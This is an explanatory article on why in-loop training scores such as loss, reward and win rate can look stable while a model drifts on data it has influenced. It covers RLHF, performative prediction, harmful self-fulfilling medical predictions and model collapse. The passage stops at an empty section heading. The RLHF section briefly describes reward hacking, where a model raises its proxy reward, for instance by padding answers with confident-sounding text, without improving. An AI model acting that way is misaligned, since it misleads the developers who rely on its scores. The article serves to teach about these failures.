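# Why Training Metrics Can Look Stable While a Model Drifts on Data It Has Influenced

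## How a model comes to shape its own training data, and which scores are watched

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters. Developers adjust these automatically until the program's outputs fit a body of data. A language model, the kind behind chatbots, takes text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Other models estimate the chance that a borrower will default or that a patient will return to hospital. In each case, developers watch a few scores, such as the loss, the reward, or the share of people who prefer the new version. When these hold still or improve, developers usually conclude that the model is no worse than before.

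That conclusion assumes that the data do not depend on the model, which is often false for a widely used model. Hardt (2026) writes in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that "the model moves the data", and lists election polls, credit scores, traffic estimates and chatbots as cases. *Self-influenced data* are training or evaluation data whose content depends on the outputs of the model in training, or of its earlier versions. An *in-loop score* is a loss, reward or preference score that developers compute on self-influenced data, or with a judge derived from the model. *Outside ground truth* means labels, measurements or text that the model and its earlier versions did not produce or alter. In-loop scores can stay level, or rise, while the model gets worse when measured against outside ground truth.

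### Loss, perplexity, entropy and KL divergence

*N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses a toy language whose only words are red, green and blue. Suppose a model has trained on text full of the word red and gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. Its loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. That is 0.22 if the word is red and 2.30 if it is blue. Over the string "red red red red blue", the average loss is 0.64. If the string is part of the data used to set the model's parameters, this average is the training loss.

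Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, which here gives 1.89, and lower values are better. It is effectively the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so a model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of exactly 3 on the same string.

A model can reach a low training loss just by memorising its training text. Developers therefore also compute the loss on a validation set, which is text of the same kind kept out of training. If the validation text is "red blue green blue red", the red-heavy model's loss rises to 1.47 and its perplexity to 4.35, which is worse than the even-handed model's perplexity of 3. Jurafsky and Martin advise saving a separate test set for the end, because a developer who repeatedly checks one set ends up tuning the model to it. They add that better perplexity does not guarantee better results in an application.

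Entropy measures how spread out a model's own probabilities are, so computing it requires no outside text. It is 1.10 for the even model, 0.64 for the red-heavy one, and 0 for a model that can produce only red. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another by averaging, over samples from the first, the difference between the log probabilities that the two assign. It is 0.46 from the red-heavy model to the even one and 0.51 in the other direction. Because its value depends on the direction, it is not strictly a distance, though engineers often call it "KL distance".

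### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Nobody can write down a formula for a good chatbot answer, but most people can say which of two answers they like better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds a training signal out of such choices. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts the process from a model that has already learned, from example answers, to respond to questions. The cycle then runs like this:

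1. The model writes two or more answers to each of many prompts.
2. People compare the answers and mark the one they prefer. The winner need not be correct, only better than its rival.
3. Developers fit a reward model to these choices. It is usually a copy of the chat model, altered to output a single number *r* for each answer. The predicted probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), so scores of 2 and 1 imply a 73% chance. Fitting adjusts the reward model until its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible.
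4. The chat model generates answers to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Most developers subtract a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the starting model, where β sets how strongly training holds the model near its origin.
5. The new model writes the answers for the next round of comparisons.

Step 5 is deliberate. Models write differently, and a reward model is most reliable on the kinds of answers people compared to produce its training data, so developers want comparisons of answers from the current model or a close relative. Lambert notes that Meta documented five such rounds for its Llama 2 chat models. People exercise real judgement in each comparison, but they can only choose between answers that the latest model generated.

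The formula in step 3 depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. An average reward of 4 from this month's reward model therefore does not show progress over an average of 3 from last month's, unless someone has put the two on a common scale. Even a well-fitted reward model is a stand-in for a trusted score. Researchers call the model's output, which training optimises, the *proxy reward*, and call the trusted score the *gold reward*. *Reward hacking* is raising the proxy without improving what it was meant to measure, or while making it worse, for example by padding answers with confident-sounding text.

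### Four routes back into the data

RLHF is one instance of a wider pattern. The plainest route is retraining on generated text or images. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the training data at round *t* as a mixture,

D_t = (1 − λ_t) D₀ + λ_t p_t,

where D₀ is the distribution of human data, p_t is the distribution of the current model's outputs, and λ_t is the share that comes from the model. At λ_t = 0.3, three examples in ten are the model's own. Sometimes developers choose the share, since generated answers are cheap and, by Lambert's account, now often better than what most human writers supply at scale. Sometimes it creeps in unnoticed, because a crawl of the web collects whatever earlier models left there, a process that *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) names "data feedback". The feared result of many such rounds is model collapse, a loss of variety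 and accuracy.

People can also filter which outputs go back into training. An image generator shows several pictures and records which one the user picks, and a chatbot offers two drafts or a thumbs-up button. Lambert describes image companies fine-tuning their models on these picks. *Curated data* is output that people or a scoring model have selected for further training. People can choose only from what the model generated, so the data still depends on the model, even though human selection makes it look independent.

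A model can also supply its own reward. For example, suppose a model produces eight solutions to a maths problem that has no answer key, and five of them end in 42. The training program treats 42 as correct because it is the most common answer, so the average reward is five eighths. After some training, all eight solutions end in 42 and the average reward is 1, whether or not 42 is correct. Rewarding the model's confidence, meaning low entropy in its answers, works in much the same way. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards differs because a program checks each answer against a known solution or runs the model's code to see if it works.

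The last way a model can shape its training data is by changing the outcomes it predicts. A bank's model rates an applicant as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments cause the applicant to default. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, use this example to introduce *performative prediction*, the study of models whose deployment changes the outcomes they predict. A prediction can also help prevent the outcome it predicts. When a hospital's model flags a patient as likely to be readmitted, staff arrange follow-up care and the patient stays well. A model retrained on that record will underestimate the risk for similar patients who don't get such care. Chatbot advice can also affect outcomes in this way, to the extent that users act on it and the results end up in later data. Researchers call a model performatively stable if retraining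 it on the data it gives rise to would leave it unchanged, but a stable model is not necessarily accurate or useful.

These routes combine easily. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models a loop in which outputs change users' preferences, those preferences determine which outputs are kept, and the generator is retrained on them. More broadly, the survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) treats any entry of outputs into later training sets as a variant of the retraining problem that lenders and hospitals face.

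### Does the reference move with the model?

Every score compares a model with a reference, such as a text, a judge, an opponent, or an answer key. The score can reveal drift only if the reference stays fixed. If the reference moves with the model, a steady score shows only that the two have stayed close together, and both may have drifted.

The three-colour language makes this exact. A model's average loss on a long text equals the entropy of whatever produced the text plus the KL divergence from that source to the model. When the source is the model itself, the divergence is zero and the loss is simply the model's own entropy. Here are three successive versions, scored on their own output and on a fixed text in which the colours appear equally often:

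| Version | Probability of red, green, blue | Perplexity on own output | Perplexity on the fixed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3.00 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.89 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.12 | 21.7 |

The model seems to have nearly mastered its task if we look only at the third column, but the fourth shows that it has almost lost two of its three words. Real pipelines usually train each version on the previous version's output, so the loss still includes some divergence between consecutive versions, but this divergence is small whenever the model changes little at each step.

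Applied to the scores that developers commonly watch, the test gives the following:

| Score | Reference | Does it move with the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss on generated data | Text from the model or its predecessor | Yes, every round |
| Reward | Reward model fitted to comparisons of earlier answers | Usually fixed within a run; moves when developers refit it on new answers |
| Win rate by a model judge | The judge's verdicts and the opponent's answers | Yes, if the judge derives from the model or the opponent is its last version |
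| User ratings | The tastes and expectations of current users | Partly |
| Loss on a fixed human test set | Text written without the model | No |
| Checks against measured facts | Answer keys, measurements, recorded outcomes | No, unless use of the model altered them |

Reward is hard to classify. A frozen reward model passes the test if read literally, because it does not change during a run, but it was trained on people's comparisons of answers that an earlier version of the chat model wrote. Training then pushes the chat model towards answers unlike any of those, where the scores may mean very little. A reference must stay fixed to reveal drift, but it can be fixed and still be wrong.

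A win rate depends on both the opponent and the judge, and either can make it misleading. If the same judge prefers each version to its predecessor 55% of the time, the model appears to be improving steadily, but the same record would result if each version leaned further into a habit the judge favours. User ratings can also change because the mix of users changes. Suppose half of a service's users rate it 5 and half rate it 2, for an average of 3.5. If the unhappy half leaves, the average rises to 5 even though the model hasn't changed.

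KL divergence from the starting model is a useful contrast because its reference is usually fixed. It reliably measures how far the model has moved, but not whether the model has improved or got worse. Lambert mentions that some developers instead use a more recent checkpoint (a saved copy from partway through training) as the reference. The divergence can then stay small at every stage while the total movement from the starting model grows.

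Measured facts need the same scrutiny. Fybish and Susnjak describe a model that predicts which patients will die. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment from patients with a high predicted risk, more of them die, and the model's accuracy on the hospital's records goes up. The recorded deaths are facts, but they are not ground truth independent of the model, because its predictions helped cause some of them.

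### Overfitting and shifts from outside

This problem differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model fits the quirks of its training examples and does badly on new ones from the same source. A validation set exposes overfitting because the training loss falls while the validation loss rises, but it doesn't expose this problem if developers draw it from the same self-influenced pool. If they split the output of version 3 above at random into training and validation halves, perplexity is about 1.12 on both, so no gap appears. Lambert separates overfitting from *over-optimisation* on similar grounds, since an over-optimised model does get better at the proxy, on new prompts as well as old, and the fault lies in the proxy.

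Data also change for reasons unrelated to any model. Fybish and Susnjak call such shifts exogenous and give the example of an ageing population, which alters a hospital's intake whatever software the hospital runs. Shifts caused by a model's deployment are endogenous, as when an automated triage system changes which patients turn up and when. The two can look identical in a chart of incoming data, but they need different responses. Retraining on recent records is a sensible response to an ageing population, but after an endogenous shift it trains the model on its own effects. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether the data would have changed had the hospital never used the model. Ordinary records rarely settle this, since they contain only the patients who came while the model was running.

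## Theory of retraining: a model can be optimal on its own data and poor overall

Ordinary records leave out the data that a different model would have led to, but the theory of performative prediction includes it explicitly. In the founding paper, *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and two colleagues assume that every possible model, described by its parameters θ, has its own distribution of data, D(θ), which appears once someone deploys that model. The function D is called the *distribution map*. If θ is a bank's rule for scoring applicants, D(θ) describes the applicants and repayments the bank would see while using that rule. The same definition covers a recommender system that shifts its users' tastes.

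The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of model θ on data point z. The parameters appear twice, once in the loss and once in the data, and ordinary training varies only the first. Developers collect data under the current model θ_t, hold those data fixed, and choose the next model:

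θ_{t+1} = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ_t).

Perdomo and colleagues call repeating this step *repeated risk minimisation*. It is an idealised form of the common practice of retraining on recent data.

A performatively stable model, θ_PS, does not change when it is retrained on the data it brings about. The performative optimum, θ_PO, is the model with the lowest performative risk. A test for stability compares all models on the data that the current model brings about, whereas a test for optimality compares them on the data that each would bring about itself. So a model can be stable even though another model would do far better if deployed. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that stability is also much easier to check. Developers can retrain once and see whether the model changes. To confirm an optimum,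 they would have to know how every other model would perform on its own data.

### When retraining settles down

Retraining may never settle on one model. Suppose a model's only parameter is its prediction θ, between 0 and 1, and people always do the opposite, so the outcome is 0 if θ is at least one half and 1 otherwise. The loss is the squared error. If developers deploy θ = 1, every outcome is 0, so retraining picks θ = 0, with a training loss of zero. Once they deploy that model, every outcome is 1, and retraining returns to θ = 1. Every training run ends with zero loss, but every deployed model has the maximum loss of 1. Keeping θ at one half would give a loss of 0.25.

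Here, a tiny change in the model, from just below one half to just above it, reverses all the data. Perdomo and colleagues rule out such jumps by assuming that the distribution map is *ε-sensitive*, which means that if two models differ by a distance d, their data distributions differ by at most εd. They measure the difference between distributions by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. A larger ε means that the model has a stronger influence on its data.

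Two more constants describe the loss. It is γ-strongly convex if it curves upward at least as steeply as a parabola with second derivative γ, so that each dataset has one clear best model. It is β-jointly smooth if its slope changes by at most β times any change in the parameters or in the data point. Retraining then converges to a single stable model whenever

ε < γ/β.

If two models are a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd. Because the loss curves upward at rate γ or more, this moves the best-fitting model by at most βεd/γ. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, and if that ratio is below 1, it converges to the same model from every starting point. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that convergence can fail if any one of these conditions does not hold. Without strong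 convexity, for instance, retraining can alternate between two models forever, however weakly the model influences its data.

Converging is one thing and converging somewhere good is another. If the loss changes by at most L_z for each unit that a data point moves, and is γ-strongly convex, then every stable model lies within

2 L_z ε/γ

of every optimum. When the influence is weak and the loss is not too steep in the data, a company that retrains until nothing changes will end up near the best model available. This is the reassuring half of the theory, and its value depends on how large the bound is in a given case.

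### A coin that reacts to its forecast

The same paper includes an example that can be worked out by hand. A coin comes with a feature X, which is +1 or −1. For coins with X = +1, the chance of heads is 0.5 + μ + εθ, and the model predicts 0.5 + θ. Coins with X = −1 are the mirror image, so we can follow only the first kind. The term εθ is the model's influence on the coin, which pushes the outcome in the direction of the prediction. The loss is again the squared error.

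With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, 70% of tosses come up heads when the model has no influence. A model fitted to these tosses has θ = 0.2 and predicts 0.70. Deploying it raises the rate of heads to 0.75. The next model predicts 0.75 and raises the rate to 0.7625. With further retraining, θ converges to the stable value, μ/(1 − ε) ≈ 0.267, while the optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.4.

| Model | θ | Predicted rate of heads | Actual rate once deployed | Deployed loss | Loss if the coin did not react |
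|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.750 | 0.190 | 0.210 |
| Stable model | 0.267 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.179 | 0.214 |
| Optimum | 0.400 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.170 | 0.250 |

The stable model is perfectly calibrated because it predicts a 76.7% chance of heads and heads come up 76.7% of the time. As retraining approaches this point, the deployed loss and the calibration improve with every round, yet the forecast moves steadily away from 0.70, the rate that would hold if nobody had used the model. Whether this counts as an error depends on the purpose. The 0.767 forecast is better for predicting how many heads will come up while the model is in use, but 0.70 is better for describing the coin itself, and nothing in the stable model's records indicates that 0.70 is the coin's own rate.

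The optimum has the lowest loss even though it is badly calibrated, predicting 0.90 when the true rate is 0.80. Expected squared error is the variance of the outcome plus the squared gap between the predicted and actual rates. The variance is greatest when heads and tails are equally likely. The optimum's overly high prediction makes heads more likely, which cuts the variance from 0.179 to 0.160, while the squared gap adds only 0.010. On a coin whose bias did not depend on the prediction, this model would do no better than predicting 50% every time.

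So a low loss may come from changing outcomes instead of predicting them better. If heads stands for a borrower who defaults, the model with the lowest performative risk has raised one group's default rate from 70% to 80% and lowered the other's from 30% to 20%. Both changes lower the loss equally, because both make outcomes easier to predict. Developers who found the performative optimum would still have to ask whether they wanted those outcomes.

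### Retraining towards the worst model

With the coin, retraining at least ends near the optimum and lowers the deployed loss on the way. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a case in which it does the reverse. The data consist of a single value, z = εθ, and the loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = −βθz + (γ/2)θ².

The first term rewards the model for agreeing with the data, and the second penalises large parameters. The loss can be negative, and lower is still better. Set γ = β = 1 and ε = 0.75, and let θ range from −1 to 1. Since ε is below γ/β = 1, retraining is certain to converge. The best model on data z is simply θ = z, so each round multiplies θ by 0.75. Starting from θ = 1, the rounds run as follows:

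| Round | Deployed θ | Data z | Loss of the deployed model | Loss of its retrained successor on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.750 | −0.250 | −0.281 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.563 | −0.141 | −0.158 |
| 2 | 0.563 | 0.422 | −0.079 | −0.089 |
| 3 | 0.422 | 0.316 | −0.044 | −0.050 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the retrained model has a lower loss on the latest data than the model it replaces, so a developer who ships updates based on that comparison would approve all of them. Yet the deployed loss, shown in the fourth column, rises with each update. Substituting z = εθ into the loss gives a performative risk of (γ/2 − εβ)θ², which here equals −0.25θ² and is highest at θ = 0. Retraining starts from one of the two best possible models and converges to θ = 0, the worst one.

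The general bound on the distance between stable models and optima still holds, but it is useless in this example. L_z is 1, so the bound is 1.5, while every model in the permitted range is within 1 of zero. If θ can range from −10 to 10, the loss at the stable point is 25 higher than at the optimum, and widening the range further can make this gap arbitrarily large.

If the influence is weakened to ε = 0.4 and nothing else changes, retraining still improves the loss within every round and still settles on θ = 0, but the performative risk is now 0.1θ², so zero is the best model. The change happens at ε = γ/(2β), half the limit for convergence. Miller and colleagues prove that below this threshold, and under a further condition on how the data distributions mix, the performative risk is always bowl-shaped, so a downhill search can find its minimum. Between the two thresholds, retraining always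 converges, but possibly on the worst model.

They compare a stable model to an echo chamber. People in a closed online community hear their views confirmed whenever they voice them, but this doesn't show how those views would hold up elsewhere. Similarly, no model outperforms θ = 0 on the data that θ = 0 produces.

Logging the deployed loss at each round would reveal this failure, because the loss rises from −0.25 towards zero. Such a log is easy to keep, and it differs from the usual check, which compares the old and new models on the latest data. It would not have revealed the problem in the coin example, where the deployed loss falls while the forecast moves away from 70%.

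### Accurate predictions that harm patients

The doctors in the earlier example made their model look more accurate by withdrawing treatment from patients with a high predicted risk. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) works out exactly when this happens, using the most common measure of a medical prediction model, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who survived a better outlook than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting a tie as half. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that always gives the survivor the better outlook has an AUC of 1.

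The main example concerns radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital that used to treat everyone decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so under the new policy they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond to it, so the hospital now treats only the patients whom radiotherapy would not help.

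Invented figures can show the effect on the AUC. Suppose half the patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 70% of the slow group and 50% of the fast group survive six months, and the model's AUC is 0.60. After the change, survival drops to 30% in the fast group and stays at 70% in the slow group. Overall survival falls from 60% to 50%, but the AUC rises to 0.70. The model is now better at distinguishing survivors from non-survivors because the hospital has widened the gap in survival between the two groups.

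A rise or fall in AUC can be good or bad, depending on the outcome the model predicts and on how doctors previously treated patients. In every case, doctors treat the patients for whom the model predicts a high probability of the outcome.

| Predicted outcome | Policy before the model | A rise in AUC means | A fall in AUC means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable, such as survival | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
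| Desirable, such as survival | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Undesirable, such as a heart attack | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Undesirable, such as a heart attack | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

In each row, only one of the two groups gets different care after the change, so a rise in AUC means that this group's outcomes have moved away from the other's. The last row covers a familiar kind of prevention programme, in which doctors start giving an effective drug to patients at high risk of a heart attack. Those patients then have fewer heart attacks, so they become harder to distinguish from everyone else and the AUC falls. A hospital that watched only the AUC might scrap the programme even though it was working.

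van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations to see whether such cases need extreme conditions. They varied how strongly the feature and the treatment affected the outcome, and whether the treatment worked differently in the two groups. The version that van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) first posted lists the settings, in which the treatment multiplied the odds of the outcome by anything from 0.4 to 2.5. Harm together with a rising AUC appeared at ordinary strengths of treatment, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. This held even when they kept only treatments that help patients on average, as approved ones usually do. The simulations show that the pattern does not depend on outlandish numbers, but they contain no patients and give no estimate of how often it occurs in hospitals.

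If a model is calibrated, meaning its predicted rates match the observed ones, both on the historical data and after deployment, then using it has not changed outcomes. Each group either gets the same treatment as before or gets a different one that works no better or worse. A model that changes patients' care for better or worse must therefore lose its calibration for some group. In the radiotherapy figures, the model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast tumours but only 30% survive, which a calibration check would show immediately. The paper notes that researchers assess calibration much less often than measures like the AUC.

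Retraining removes the warning. If the hospital refits its model to the new records, the model will predict 30% for the fast group, which is correct under the current policy. Doctors will keep withholding radiotherapy from that group, and later records will match the prediction. The refitted model is calibrated, has a higher AUC than the original, and is performatively stable. Only the older records show that these patients used to do better.

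*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes how a policy like this can continue after the reasons for it no longer hold. In its hypothetical example, a hospital denies a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%, which rules out certain stem-cell transplant recipients. The machine might later improve enough to be worthwhile for them, but the hospital would never find out because none of them receives it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. Even the second kind can obstruct learning, because when a patient dies after doctors stop treatment, the record is the same whether or not the treatment would have saved them. One remedy, proposed in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026), is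 to give less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This requires a record of which outcomes were influenced, and it leaves less data to learn from.

The formal results assume a deliberately simple setting. The model uses one feature with two values, the treatment and the outcome are each yes or no, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients does not change. Real hospitals meet few of these conditions. The table does not cover continuous risk scores or earlier policies that already varied from patient to patient, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave those extensions to later work. They recommend the table only for judging a model already in use without a proper trial.

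### Later conditions and methods

The original convergence theorem requires a loss that is strongly convex in the model's parameters, which excludes neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) instead requires a loss that is strongly convex in the predictions, as squared error is, since people usually react to a model's predictions and don't know its parameters. If the data also depend smoothly on the predictions, retraining converges to a stable set of predictions or to a small neighbourhood of one. This result needs a stricter notion of smoothness than the original theorem does, under which any data point possible under one model must be possible under all of them. The paper confirms the result with neural networks on real data with a simulated reaction, in which rejected applicants redraw some of their features and try again.

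Kehrenberg and colleagues review many other extensions. The original theory assumes that deploying the same model at any time always produces the same data. In *stateful* versions, the new data also depend on the previous data, as when applicants can adjust their finances only gradually. Retraining still converges under similar conditions, and a similar bound limits the distance to the long-run optimum. For smooth losses that are not convex, the theory guarantees only that retraining reaches a model where the slope of the loss is small. Other work covers several deployers at once, such as banks that compete for the same customers and affect each other's data. Nearly all of these results concern stability, so they extend the conditions under which retraining settles on a model but don't show that the model is useful.

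A second group of methods tries to minimize the performative risk directly. The slope of this risk has two parts: how the loss changes with the model while the data stay fixed, and how it changes because the data move. Unlike these methods, retraining uses only the first part. In the example by Miller and colleagues, the first part is +0.25 at θ = 1, so retraining lowers θ. But the second part is −0.75, which makes the full slope −0.5, so lowering θ increases the risk. Since θ is already at its upper limit, the right decision is to leave the model unchanged.

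Computing the second part requires some knowledge of the distribution map. One approach is to deploy a variety of models, fit a mathematical description of how the data change in response, and optimise against that description. If the description has the wrong form, the result may be wrong too. Another approach is to treat each deployment as an experiment and use a known limit on ε to rule out models that cannot be good. Both approaches require developers to deploy models they do not expect to be the best, and to wait for people to react.

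### The unknown strength of the influence

All the theorems take ε as given. Whether the stable model is excellent or terrible can depend on ε, but ordinary records are usually not enough to determine its value. For example, the stable coin model correctly predicts 76.7% heads. A coin with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25 produces exactly these data, but so does a coin with μ = 0.267 that the model does not affect at all. More tosses under the same model cannot distinguish the two coins. Tosses under a second model would, because the rate of heads would change only for the first coin. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this as a lack of coverage in data that come from a single model.

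Recording a real distribution map would mean deploying many models and watching how people respond to each. Nobody is known to have done so. It would be expensive and in some settings unethical, and the response can take years, as with borrowers who must rebuild their finances before they reapply. Experiments in this field therefore mostly use a real dataset and simulate the reaction. Perdomo and colleagues, working with credit records, assumed that each applicant would shift certain features by ε times the model's weight on them, without changing who defaulted. Such an experiment can confirm that retraining behaves as the theorems predict for the ε the experimenters chose, but it doesn't measure how strongly real applicants would react.

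Limiting the damage does not require knowing the full map. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well a model that has influenced its training sample will do on the wider population. Their worst case is a second kind of echo chamber. For example, a navigation company might test a routing model on drivers in San Francisco, who follow its forecasts and make them come true, and then release it across the Bay Area, where drivers do the opposite. The test results would look excellent but would be as misleading as possible about how the model performs across the Bay Area.

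Rodemann and colleagues' guarantees weaken as the share of people who respond to the model grows, so there is a trade-off between changing people's outcomes and learning from them. They took records of 60,147 Germans who lost their jobs in 2012, of whom 1,816 (3%) had at least one changed feature 14 days later, and treated these changes as responses to a model that assigns job training. With 95% confidence, the retrained model's loss on the population would then exceed its training loss by no more than 0.3, of which 0.01 comes from random sampling and 0.29 from the 3% who changed. This is a wide margin, since predicting 50% for everyone has a loss of only 0.69 on the same scale. They call the exercise a mere illustration, because a real application would need records of past predictions, which institutions seldom have.

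## Theory of repeated refitting: how samples and user selection narrow a model

A lender has to guess how its model changes the data, but for a generative model that trains only on its own output, the distribution map is known exactly, because D(θ) is the distribution of model θ's output. If each round supplied infinitely many samples, refitting would return the same model, so every model, however bad, would be performatively stable. A model's loss on its own output is the entropy of that output, so the performative optimum is a model that always produces the same thing.

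In practice, each round of refitting uses a limited number of samples, and people often choose which outputs to include. Limited sampling alone is enough to narrow a model. Selection narrows it faster, and in a direction that looks like improvement.

### Refitting without selection

Suppose the original data follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The first model is a Gaussian fitted to 100 samples of these data, and each later model is a Gaussian fitted to 100 samples from its predecessor. The fitting method is maximum likelihood, which picks the mean *m* and variance *v* that make the samples most probable. That means *m* is the sample average and *v* is the average squared distance from it. Samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the fitted variance comes out, on average, at 99% of the predecessor's. With *n* samples per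 generation, after *t* generations,

expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^t,

which is 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37 when both numbers are 100.

The average loss of such a model is

- on its own output: ½ ln(2πe·v)
- on the original data: ½ ln(2πv) + (1 + m²)/(2v)

The first formula also gives the training loss, because maximum likelihood sets *v* to the variance of the training sample. Both losses start at 1.42. When the variance reaches 0.37, the loss on the model's own data has fallen to 0.92, while the loss on the original data has risen to 1.78, even if the mean has stayed at zero.

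The mean starts at zero, but each fit shifts it by a random error with variance v/n, and nothing pulls it back. The expected value of m² is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^t, or 0.63 after 100 generations. With that value, the second formula gives a higher loss on the original data, about 2.65. As with the three-colour language, a validation set drawn from each generation's own samples would show neither the drift nor the higher loss.

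The narrowing affects unusual cases most. In the original data, 1 value in 22 lies more than 2 away from zero, and 1 in 370 lies more than 3 away. At a variance of 0.37, and ignoring the drift of the mean, these rates fall to roughly 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1.4 million. The share of values within 1 of zero rises from 68% to 90%, so someone who read a few dozen outputs would probably not notice anything missing.

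Rare words can disappear in a similar way. If a word occurs once in a sample of 100 words, the refitted model gives it a probability of 0.01, and the chance that it is absent from the next sample of 100 is 0.99^100, or 37%. If it is absent, the next refit gives it a probability of zero and it can never return. The model's loss on any original text containing the word is then infinite, but its training loss is unaffected because the text it generates never contains the word.

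### Why averages hide the loss

A word with a 1% share of the text keeps an *expected* share of 1% in every later generation. Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proves this for very general kinds of data. The paper also proves that without fresh data the distribution always ends up concentrated on a single, randomly determined point. The two results are consistent because the word takes over the whole language in about 1 run out of 100 and vanishes in the rest.

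The Gaussian has the same property. Its expected variance and expected squared drift always add up to 1 (here 0.37 + 0.63). Pooling the outputs of many independent runs would therefore give a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, as in the original data, even though nearly every run had narrowed around its own centre.

The average variance of 0.37 after 100 generations understates how much a typical run narrows. The median is about 0.13, and around three runs in four fall below 0.37. About 8% end up wider than they began, which pulls the average up.

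Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, give a starker version. They assume the mean is known, which removes the downward bias, so the expected variance stays at 1 forever. The variance still goes to zero in almost every run. Meanwhile the expected squared error of the variance is

(1 + 2/n)^t − 1,

which grows without limit. With 100 samples and 100 generations it is 6.2, though nearly nine runs in ten have a squared error below 1. Some researchers define model collapse as a growing average error and others as vanishing variety. In this example both happen, but a minority of runs with exploding variance accounts for most of the average error, and a company that trains one line of models gets one run.

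### How fast a model collapses

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove how long the process can take. For a Gaussian that starts with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that the standard deviation still exceeds ε after *t* generations is at most

(1/ε) · e^(−t/(4n − 1)).

With 100 samples per generation, the bound guarantees with 95% confidence that the standard deviation is below 0.1 after about 2,100 generations, or about 212,000 with 10,000 samples. The proof uses a variance estimate that divides by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant, so random error alone is enough to cause the collapse. The same bound holds for plain maximum likelihood, whose bias speeds up the collapse.

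A word's survival time is roughly proportional to its count in the original data. If a word occurs *c* times in that data, the probability that it is still present after *t* generations is about 1 − e^(−c·g), where g lies between 1/t and 3/t. After 100 generations g is close to 0.02, so the chance of survival is 2% for a word that occurred once, 18% for one that occurred ten times and 86% for one that occurred a hundred times. Suresh and colleagues stress that this loss is slow for large datasets, which is true for common words and phrases. A rare name or an uncommon medical condition may disappear much sooner, because its count may be small even in a large dataset.

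Larger samples slow the drift, and Xu and colleagues calculate how quickly they must grow to stop it. In the simplest case, where the model estimates only a mean and the variance is fixed at 1, the expected squared error after many rounds is 1/n for the original fit plus 1/n_t for every later round, where n_t is that round's sample size. This sum grows without limit if the sample size stays constant, and also, though very slowly, if the sample size grows in proportion to the round number. Only faster growth keeps it finite. Doubling the sample every round holds the total error to 2/n, but a process that started with 100 samples would need about 100 million by round 20. Growing the sample with the square of the round number holds the error to about 2.6/n and requires 40,000 samples by the same round. Estimators with substantial bias require even faster growth.

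Fresh data from the original source are the other remedy. Borkar proves that with any fixed share of fresh data, however small, the long-run average of the model's distribution matches the source. Each individual model is still noisier than a direct sample would be, and the smaller the fresh share, the greater the noise. For example, if two words are equally common in the source and each round has 100 samples, a word's share in a model fitted directly to the source has a standard deviation of 0.05. This rises to 0.11 if 10% of each round is fresh, and to 0.29 if 1% is. At 1%, the model will often use one word for four-fifths of its text, even though its long-run average is correct. Whether old data are kept or replaced also matters a great deal, as the experiments on retraining show.

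### Selection by users with fixed tastes

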